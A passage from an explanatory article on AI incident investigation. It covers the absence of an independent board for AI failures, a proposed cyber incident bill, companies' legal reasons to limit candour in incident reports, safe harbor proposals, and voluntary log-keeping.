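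AI has no counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board. Two experts at the Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that Senator Markey has introduced a bill to create a five-member board that could demand evidence about major cyber incidents and collect anonymised reports of near misses, but the bill has not become law.

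Companies also have a legal reason to be less candid. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what failed and when engineers knew about it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to run some investigations under a lawyer's direction, which may keep the findings confidential. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and honest reports.

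The pilot's immunity would be a poor model for these arrangements if it also protected companies from paying for harm, because they would have less reason to prevent the next incident. A narrower rule could protect the engineer who writes a report and keep the report out of court, while letting victims prove the same facts from the logs. That would work only if companies had to keep the logs, and the October guidance makes keeping them voluntary.
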